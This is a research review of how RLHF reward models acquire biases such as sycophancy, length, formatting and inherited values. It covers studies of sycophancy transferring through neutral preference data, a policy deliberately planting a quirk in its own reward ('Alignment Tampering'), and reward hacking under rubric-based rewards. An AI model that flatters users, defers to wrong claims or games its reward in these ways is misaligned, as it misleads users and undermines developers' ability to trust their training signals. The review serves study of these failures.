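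Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer $c$ points above the suggested one without a hint, and agreement with the user adds $a$ points to the suggested answer. With the hint, the model then scores the suggested answer higher whenever $a > c$. On this reading, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's agreement bonus exceeded the correct answer's lead on 24% of the questions. The AllenAI model's 58% could come from a larger bonus, or from the same bonus and narrower leads.

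The newer models, then, usually have the information needed to pick the right answer, but agreement with the user can outweigh it. This counts against the idea that reward models are sycophantic because they never learned to recognize correct answers. The pattern fits the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which networks had learned the right feature but their last layer gave it too little weight.

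### Why removing one direction does not work

If sycophancy were a simple bonus for agreement, researchers might be able to remove it from the numbers that reach a reward model's last layer. Fein and colleagues estimated a direction for agreement by comparing the average numbers for answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and answers that did not, then removed each answer's component along that direction. Similar corrections reduced biases related to length, expressions of doubt and, in several models, position.

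For sycophancy, the correction mostly made reward models less likely to side with wrong suggestions but also less likely to benefit from correct ones. Across five reward models and four benchmarks, the rate of siding with wrong suggestions fell in 17 of 20 cases, often by only a few points. Among questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, the share it got right after a correct one fell in 18 of 20 cases. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on BigBench, the first rate dropped from 36.5% to 16.0% and the second from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the AllenAI model on maths questions, siding with wrong suggestions increased and the benefit from correct ones still fell.

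Some loss of useful agreement was to be expected, because agreeing with a user who is right looks the same as agreeing with one who is wrong until somebody checks the facts. A direction for agreement in general therefore covers both. Developers would like to remove only unwarranted agreement, but Fein and colleagues found no clear direction for it. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of agreement apart, and it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling long answers from short ones.

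Agreement in general did not depend only on the deleted direction either. After the correction, the Llama-based Skywork model still favoured 47% of wrong suggestions on maths questions, down from 51%, so the user's suggestion must have influenced the score in other ways too. Sycophancy is therefore not a simple feature in the way length is, and Fein and colleagues class it as a high-complexity bias.

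However, a bias that is hard to remove is not always hard to learn, and the early-commitment argument is about learning. A pretrained network may detect agreement easily even if it represents agreement in several places. In this test, the agreeing answer also repeats words from the user's message, and repetition could be almost as easy to detect as length. To check this, the user could mention the wrong option without endorsing it, for example by attributing it to a friend who is usually mistaken. If the reward model still favoured that option, repetition would be a better explanation than deference to the user.

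### Which explanation fits better?

Label bias can explain a good deal of sycophancy, since raters in some datasets do favour agreement and sometimes miss falsehoods. But it does not easily explain how often the newer reward models reverse a correct ranking. A reward model that matched raters perfectly would put the wrong answer first only where more than half of raters would choose it. On the maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model put the user's wrong answer first 51% of the time. It seems unlikely that most raters would prefer a wrong answer to so many school maths problems because a user had suggested it, since crowd workers usually chose the truth over much more persuasive falsehoods.

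The over-broad association that Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe fits these results better. Agreement is often appropriate and should be rewarded, but the training data may contain too few wrong suggestions about maths for the reward model to learn when it shouldn't be. This is partly a shortcut, but the model need not have learned it early and failed to replace it. Fein and colleagues had no human choices on the same questions, so we don't know how much the reward model exaggerates raters' preference for agreement.

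Collecting those choices would be the most direct way to separate the explanations. If raters' log-odds matched the reward model's score gaps, the labels would be enough to explain the bias, provided the raters resembled those who labelled the training data. Larger gaps in the reward model would show that training or the starting model had added to the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues made a similar comparison for mildly flattering wording and found that reward models preferred it no more than raters did, but most of their prompts expressed opinions, for which no answer was plainly false.

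Anthropic's labels favour agreement much more for valid claims than for invalid moral ones, which allows another test. A reward model that had learned the labels accurately would show the same difference on new prompts, whereas one that had learned a general preference for agreement would reward it about equally for both. Researchers could also have fact-checkers relabel the pairs, then train a second reward model on the new labels from the same starting point. If the second model were not sycophantic, the original labels would be the likely cause of the first model's sycophancy. If it were, scores from copies saved during training could show whether it favoured agreement from the start or developed that preference during training.

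## What do the pretrained model and machine-written data contribute?

Reward models can pick up biases that no human rater holds, either from the pretrained language model they start from or from the language models that write the answers they compare. A bias from the pretrained model complicates the early-commitment argument. The order in which the reward model learned from preference pairs can't have caused a bias that was there before training on them, so the argument can only explain such a bias if the commitment happened during pretraining.

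### Values inherited from the starting model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study with this method compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

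To see how general this was, the researchers tested ten leading reward models using 54 versions of the question and a word list validated by psychologists. The list separates "agency" words, which concern individual achievement ("success", "skills"), from "communion" words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

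The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even in versions that had only been pretrained, so the split existed before any training on preference data.

The ten public reward models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical pairs and settings. When they trained on 77,000 pairs for two passes, the difference between the two reward models was largest at the start and then narrowed. It stabilized about a third of the way through training, so some difference remained and the second pass hardly changed it. More pairs did help, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still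 differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, though that developer's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may have preserved its leanings as well.

This experiment is the closest anyone has come to the missing test of persistence, in which reward models that start out different train on the same data. The models stayed different for a long time, which supports the idea that what a network learns first can last. A leaning on whether love is greater than freedom probably survives because few preference pairs bear on the question, so the labels seldom contradict it. The shrinking gradient in the early-commitment argument is probably not the cause. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text, since Llama and Gemma also differ in size and design. One-word answers to odd questions are also far from what reward models usually score.

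An inherited leaning can enter a policy twice, because developers often start the policy and the reward model from the same family. Suppose that the reward model's score is $r_0 + c\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so that it gives a small bonus to whatever the starting model already found probable. The best policy is then

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+ct}\; e^{t\,r_0(x,y)}$$

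With $c = 0.1$ and a tilt $t$ of 25, the exponent is 3.5. An answer that starts out twice as probable as another becomes about 11 times as probable, even if $r_0$ scores them equally. The drift penalty does not prevent this, because it pulls the policy toward the same starting model.

### Was sycophancy there before preference training?

Nobody has run the same experiment for sycophancy in reward models. The evidence comes from language models at different stages of training, and the early results conflicted. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same behaviour in Google's largest pretrained PaLM models and reported that it grew with model size. But another researcher reran one of the opinion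 tests on OpenAI's models that year and found little or no sycophancy in the pretrained ones. Only later models that had been instruction-tuned clearly agreed with the user.

Counting changed answers can mislead, because an answer changes only if the user's influence outweighs the model's confidence. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately, using multiple-choice questions that the model got right by itself. The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of a wrong option, and the push is how much of this gap disappears when the prompt includes a claim for the wrong option:

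$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model switches to the wrong option only if the claim shifts it toward that option by at least as much as the right option's original lead. If a claim shifts two models by 2, a model with a lead of 1 will switch, but a model with a lead of 5 won't. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, so a post-trained model can change its answer less often than its pretrained version even when the claim shifts both by the same amount.

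By this measure, a professor's claim moved every pretrained model more than an unreliable stranger's. But much of the effect involved no deference, since the bare sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement across all the models. A reward model built on such a network might also respond to mere repetition, and Fein and colleagues' sycophancy test could not rule this out.

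In conversation, by contrast, the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had low confidence in. In the Tülu 3 family, models did this most often after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example conversations, and less often after preference training. In OLMo 2, it became more common with every stage of training.

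Yang and colleagues followed three other kinds of sycophancy through three open training pipelines: abandoning a correct answer after the user argues against it, siding with the user's opinion, and flattering or sparing the user when giving personal advice.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
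| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Sides with opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Flatters or spares user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

The high rates in the first column of the first test seem to contradict the finding that pretrained models keep their answers, but the rebuttals in that test included reasons and citations, and pretrained models hold their answers less firmly. On the other two tests, most of the increase came before preference training.

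That doesn't rule out preference labels as a cause. Other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may come from the labels used to train them. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the developers of those models have not published their methods.

The result also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Sharma and colleagues tested the 52-billion-parameter assistant that Perez and colleagues had studied. During reinforcement learning, the assistant increasingly shifted its feedback toward what the user hoped to hear and its answers toward what the user suggested, but its tendency to repeat a user's mistakes showed no clear trend.

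Developers often train reward models from an instruction-tuned model, which is already sycophantic. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a suggested answer began to sway OLMo 2 within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. If reward models inherit this tendency, their bias toward agreement does arise early, but before they see any preference data. One could test this by training two reward models on the same preference pairs, one starting from a pretrained model and the other from its fine-tuned version, and comparing how highly they score agreement.

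### Neutral pairs that pass on sycophancy

Preference training more than doubled one form of sycophancy in OLMo 3, although the preference data contained almost nothing sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues traced the increase to the models that had written the answers in that data (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

Researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged each correct answer with one of 11 objections, such as "That's wrong! Try again." The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. About half of the DPO data was made without raters. In that half, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model changed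 its correct answer after 13.6% of the objections, and the tiny one after 0.6%.

Training on only these pairs raised OLMo 3's rate to more than a third. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs.

Blank and colleagues had a language model grade every pair to check whether the labels rewarded agreement, as Shapira and colleagues describe. About 6% of chosen answers and 6% of rejected ones agreed with a stance the user had taken. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen 10.6% of the time, so the labels that were relevant to sycophancy mostly counted against it. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact.

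The Bradley–Terry model shows how the trait can pass through anyway. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. The only thing that the labels record is authorship, and the score that predicts them best is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

This score rewards anything that $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not it makes the answer better. If the score carried over to conversations in which the user objects, giving in would earn $\log(0.136/0.006) \approx 3.1$ points and standing firm would earn $\log(0.864/0.994) \approx -0.1$. It would predict that an answer that gives in beats one that stands firm 96% of the time, even though neither $C$ nor $R$ gave in often.

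Blank and colleagues tested this idea with 15 pairs of models as writers of the answers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The more sycophantic writer was usually also the more capable one, so capability might explain this result. OLMo 2 is an exception, because its 7-billion-parameter version gave in more often than its 32-billion-parameter one (46% against 27%). Preferring the smaller model's answers produced a sycophancy rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% for preferring the larger model's. The difference is modest, but it is in the direction that the writers' sycophancy predicts, not their capability.

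Sycophancy grew with size in the Llama 3 models, from 24% at 1 billion parameters to 45% at 8 billion, and broadly in Qwen3, but it fell in OLMo 2. All of these models had been trained further after pretraining, which may explain the differences. In models that had only been pretrained, Yao and colleagues found that claims in the prompt still influenced answers at every size up to 72 billion parameters.

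The choice of which models write the answers may also explain why studies disagree about preference training. In Tülu 3, which used answers from a large pool of models, DPO lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the answers to the same prompts with the two Qwen models, DPO raised it to 27%. The wording of the objection also matters. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, which left little room for an increase.

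Some of the transfer could come from following instructions. Qwen3-32B follows instructions far better than Qwen3-0.6B, and several of the objections are instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately." A model that learned to follow instructions would give in more often even if it had learned nothing about agreement.

Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, but this had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar failure on the same data. Each pair apparently contributes very little. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen pairs raised the rate only from 12% to 14%, and it took about 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the released DPO model.

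A bias that grows this slowly doesn't look like a simple feature that training picks up first. In Park and colleagues' DPO run, by contrast, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The bias is also hard to call an error of learning, since a model that predicted these labels perfectly would have it too. The experiments used DPO and six related methods, all of which train the policy directly on preference data, so the effect on a separate reward model remains untested. But reward models do respond to authorship. Those in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* relied heavily on which model had written an answer, and those that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to text typical of one Qwen model.

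### Quirks that accompany better answers

A model can also bias its own reward. The policy usually writes the answers that raters compare, so any quirk that tends to appear in its better answers will also appear in the preferred ones. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created such a quirk by training a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

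In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with the word in 76.9% of matched pairs. After PPO against this reward model, every answer mentioned AI, up from about a fifth.

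The experiment rules out label bias more clearly than any test on real data, because the judge that supplied the labels was biased against the feature the reward model learned to favor. Human raters given the same task also mostly chose the answers that mentioned AI, because those answers were better.

When Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs of this kind into Anthropic's ordinary preference data, a 5% share was enough to make best-of-N select the quirk about as strongly as before. A reward model trained on the original biased pairs also produced the quirk in models that had never had it, though the effect was smaller. In one of these models, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21%.

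A policy can pick up a quirk during training even if its reward model does not favour that quirk. When answers were otherwise matched, four public reward models all preferred the ones that did not mention AI. Yet best-of-N with any of them still selected more answers that mentioned AI, because those answers were better in other ways. The covariance formula predicts this, because it depends on how the behaviour and the score vary together in the policy's own answers.

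Early commitment adds little to this explanation. When only one answer in a pair mentioned AI, that answer won 99.7% of the time, so a rule based on the word alone would have removed about 99% of the gradient toward judging quality in those pairs. But in more than half of the pairs, both answers or neither mentioned AI, so the rule could not favor either one. The reward model evidently learned to judge quality from these pairs while also learning the quirk, because the trained policies' answers improved as they mentioned AI more often.

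The link between the quirk and quality was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. When the answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better, best-of-16 still tripled their share, from 11% to 33%, but it did not raise their share when they were no better. The Qwen pairs in OLMo 3's data may be a natural example, since the model that wrote the better answers also gave in more often.

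### A few hundred pairs can set a format preference

A reward model can learn a strong bias toward bold text or lists from less than 1% of its training data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs labelled by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained the format being tested. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs in which the two answers differed only in format. A model with no format bias would choose the formatted answer half the time.

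| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.7% amounts to at most 500 pairs, but these were the only pairs in the data that contained any information about the format. No other pair could provide contrary evidence, and within each added pair only the format could explain the label. The evidence about a feature depends on how many pairs differ in that feature and which way their labels point, and here all the labels favored the same format.

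As in the list test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the rates in the table show only which version scored higher, so even a tiny bonus could produce them.

Real data can be almost as one-sided about rare features. Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of UltraFeedback's answers, so a few hundred pairs may determine how a reward model scores it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the full dataset, it preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%.

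The reward model in the first row of the table may have inherited a slight bias toward bold text from the instruction-tuned Llama model that the researchers started from, which already used bold heavily in its own answers. The reward model's preference data contained no bold text, yet it scored the bold answer higher in 57.5% of test pairs. With only 200 pairs, that result is barely distinguishable from chance.

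These results show that a simple feature needs very little support in the labels to gain influence, but they don't establish the early-commitment argument's claim that timing matters. Zhang and colleagues mixed the biased pairs in with the rest of the data, so we don't know whether the same few hundred pairs would have had more influence at the start of training than at the end.

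## Do larger models, more data or other kinds of reward make the biases go away?

The description-length theory predicts that more preference pairs should weaken a reward model's length bias if the model relies on length because it has seen too few pairs to learn anything better. It also predicts that more pairs won't remove a bias that the labels contain. The largest studies support the first prediction and leave the second mostly untested. Other kinds of reward avoid some of the biases but have other problems.

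### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Votes decided which answer in each pair counted as better. The models saw each pair only once. The researchers tested them throughout training, so the results show how an actual reward model's reliance on length changes as it learns.

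Early in training, the model picked the winner in 82% of held-out pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Its accuracy then stayed roughly level on pairs won by the longer answer and rose steadily on the others with each doubling of the data. The correlation between length and the models' choices also tended to fall with more data and larger models, though it stayed above the correlation between length and the votes.

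Accuracy rose only on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, so length must have lost weight relative to the rest of the score. If the model had only learned more about quality and kept the same length bonus, that correlation would also have fallen, but accuracy should have risen on both groups of pairs. Later training can evidently weaken an early reliance on length.

The study is less clear about whether the model learned to use length before quality. A model that used only length would have scored 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. If quality and length each add a fixed amount to an otherwise random score, the measured accuracies of 82% and 57% imply that quality already counted for about one and a half times as much as length. If length ever counted for more than quality, it did so before that measurement.

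More data helped only the larger models. On maths, code and knowledge questions, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none.

More data did not improve results at any model size on tests that measure agreement with people's or GPT-4's preferences. Wang and colleagues suspected that the labels were biased towards style while their models were becoming less responsive to it, so they refitted the results with separate weights for length, lists, headings and bold text. The adjustment changed the results considerably for votes from Chatbot Arena and for GPT-4's labels, but hardly at all for a dataset whose annotators had followed strict guidelines. More data still brought no improvement after the adjustment, and they could not fully explain why.

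The models' correlation with length always stayed above that of the votes, so the experiment could not show whether the decline would stop at the votes' level. The DPO result in *Selective Tie Learning* suggests that it would. In that result, two statistics determine how much a model relies on a proxy, and collecting more pairs of the same kind changes neither of them.

### One recipe at different sizes

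In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained seven reward models on the same 26 million pairs. From smallest to largest, the four models built on Qwen3 lost 35.5, 33.3, 24.2 and 21.8 points between the easy and hard settings of RM-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama lost only 10.5 points, so size was not the only influence. An older 70-billion-parameter model, which another team trained on different data, lost 38 points, more than the smallest V2 model.

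Fein and colleagues tested the smallest and largest of the Qwen3 models for other biases. The table combines their results with the RM-Bench scores.

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when style favours the wrong answer | 35.5 points | 21.8 points |
| Sides with a wrong suggestion from the user | 43% | 24% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt | 30.6 points | 23.1 points |
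| Variation with the correct option's position, maths | 17.2 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy lost when a correct maths answer is padded | 11.8 points | 13.9 points |

The first four biases shrank but did not disappear. Some of the improvement may come from larger score margins for correct answers rather than smaller biases. The penalty on padded answers did not shrink, although the larger model has 13 times as many parameters. This is consistent with the penalty coming from the training data, since a larger model should learn the data's preferences at least as well as a smaller one. However, two models from one family are weak evidence.

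### Better labels

Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs did not improve their reward model, while adding filtered pairs kept improving it. With about 290,000 filtered pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

To filter the data, people first checked a small set of labels, using search engines to verify facts and running code to see whether it worked. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The researchers repeatedly looked for pairs like those the current reward model got wrong.

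Annotators' labels helped much more when the annotators had tools. Labels based on only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had written guidance for each pair, and 3.2 points when they had search and other tools as well. In a related test, labels from language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

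Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the Llama-based model on extra pairs that the filter had rejected, with the labels reversed. The gap between its scores on the easy and hard settings of RM-Bench fell from 10.5 points to 4.1. Earlier reward models may therefore have learned some of their preference for style from wrong labels in public data. But the recipe also seeks out pairs that expose the model's mistakes, so its success doesn't show how much of the preference came from the labels and how much from shortcuts.

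### Reward models that reason first

An ordinary reward model scores an answer in a single pass through the network, which leaves little room to check a calculation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained language models to write out an assessment before choosing between two answers. For maths and code, the model solves the problem and compares both answers with its own solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and applies them.

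In training, the model first imitates about 8,700 assessments in which stronger models had to justify a label they were given. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the preference label and −1 when it doesn't. Neither the soundness of the reasoning nor the fairness of the criteria affects this reward. If raters favoured flattery, a model could get full reward by choosing the flattering answer and inventing a respectable reason for it. Reasoning can correct errors that come from not checking an answer, but this training doesn't reward the model for departing from biased labels.

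The gains are clearest where answers can be checked. The best RM-R1 model scored 91.8% on the maths part of RM-Bench, compared with 73% for the best earlier model. Its overall score was 83.9%, while J1 and EvalPlanner, two similar systems with 70 billion parameters, scored between 82% and 83%. The Llama-based Skywork-V2 model scored 92.8% without writing any reasoning. On this benchmark, better data helped more than reasoning. These averages combine pairs where style favours the right answer with pairs where it favours the wrong one, so they don't show how much style still affects the models' judgements.

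*WorldPM* compares two automatic evaluations that use a language model as the judge, Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard. The Arena Hard judge is asked to reason and to value concise answers, while the Alpaca Eval judge is only asked which answer people would prefer. Alpaca Eval's scores closely followed answer length unless they were corrected for it, but a similar correction barely changed Arena Hard's trends. Because the evaluations differ in both their instructions and their use of reasoning, Arena Hard's lower sensitivity to length may come mostly from asking for concision.

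### Rewards from written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions the risk of bleeding", each with a weight. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. When all the weights are positive, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Developers can read the criteria, so this reward is easier to inspect than a learned score.

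Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with rubric-based rewards. To test whether the gains were real, they had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes included accepting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were only on the right topic.

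Even with a good grader, training produced answers that the three models generally preferred only when they judged by the rubric. On medical questions, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the starting model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

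The rubrics' weights may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each reward including a particular item and one against false statements. An accurate answer that includes three of the items scores 0.4, while a longer answer that includes five but makes a false claim scores 0.5.

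During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Longer answers tended to meet more of these criteria, but not more of the other criteria. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the weights to test whether they caused the padding.

Length by itself may not raise scores when judges use a rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges tested (correlations of 0.60 to 0.74). Yet models that typically wrote 2.3 times as much as others scored no better on average. The judges apparently rewarded answers for covering more, which usually takes more words.

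Those answers were only a few hundred characters long, and nobody had trained the writers against the judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that when models were trained against rubric graders, a measure of how appropriate their answers were fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In medicine, a model could easily earn credit by naming things, while science criteria usually required derivations. In all four areas, though, adding correct material that no criterion had asked for raised the reward.

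Training with rubric rewards can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers to health questions fell from 683 tokens to 425 with human-written rubrics, and to 364 with the paper's own method. The starting model's answers were long, which left more room to cut.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes raising the weight of each criterion against unwanted content until violating it lowers an answer's score by at least as much as adding more content could raise it. In the invented rubric, tripling the weight of the criterion against false statements gives the accurate answer 0.50 and the longer one 0.42. The fault in this example is entirely in the written weights, so policies can become verbose even when no reward model has learned a shortcut from preference pairs.

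### Rewards that a program checks

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running code against tests. This reward has no length bias or sycophancy, because a correct answer gets the same score whether it is brief, padded, blunt or flattering.

Rewarding only correctness can still spread behaviours that accompany correct answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long answers are correct 80% of the time while short ones are correct 60% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then under the formula for the tilted policy the share of long answers rises to at most 57%, however strong the tilt. If a learned score also adds a bonus for length itself, the share approaches 100% as the tilt grows.

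Rewarding a model with a program that checks its answers protects against these biases only in what the program checks. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that rewarding only the final answer can encourage guessing and invented reasoning, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a valid derivation. For advice, essays and most conversation, no program can decide which answer is better, so developers need some other reward. Flattery and padding are also hardest to distinguish from real help in these tasks.

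### What a released model reveals

Companies seldom publish the reward models behind their main products. They do publish system cards, which describe tests of a finished model's behaviour and may report how often it is sycophantic. That rate is only indirect evidence about the reward model, because it also depends on the starting model, the other rewards and the strength of training.

The same published rate of agreement with false claims can result from a reward that penalizes agreement or one that favors it, depending on the starting model. Suppose a released model agrees with false claims 10% of the time, and its developer trained it with a tilt of 5. If the starting model agreed 30% of the time, the reward must have scored agreement about 0.27 points lower than correction. If the starting model agreed only 2% of the time, the reward must have scored agreement about 0.34 points higher.

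A developer can settle whether the reward favoured a behaviour by publishing how it scored answers with and without that behaviour. OpenAI published this comparison for its models' mentions of goblins, but not for the flattery seen after its GPT-4o update.

### What RewardBench 2 can detect

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a reward model ranks a good answer above bad ones. The Llama-based Skywork-V2 model led its leaderboard. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most from real users, in six areas. Five cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. In these, the reward model must pick the one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the model must score all the right answers above the wrong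 ones without favouring one right answer too strongly.

None of RewardBench 2's six areas varies length, confidence or agreement with the user while holding quality fixed. A reward model can therefore have a strong bias and still score well if the bias rarely decides these comparisons. In the leading Skywork model, for example, Fein and colleagues' correction for expressions of doubt reduced the accuracy lost on hedged answers from 27.1 points to 0.8, but changed the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.1 points.

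The benchmark is better at predicting whether a reward model will select correct answers. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results, mostly on tests of maths, code, knowledge and following instructions. The scores predicted the results of PPO training poorly. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some higher-scoring ones produced worse policies because they came from a different starting model than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model rather than use the model itself.

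Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another, even if the test includes perfect knowledge of each answer's quality. This is because two reward models can give the same scores to the test answers but different scores to the answers that a policy learns to write.

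One experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against the leading Skywork reward model with an added penalty on length. The answers became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The penalty may directly cause some of the overconfidence, since leaving out caveats makes answers shorter.

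Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for reward model biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without creating or strengthening another. They recommend testing corrections on answers from at least two policies, after best-of-N selection or training, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.
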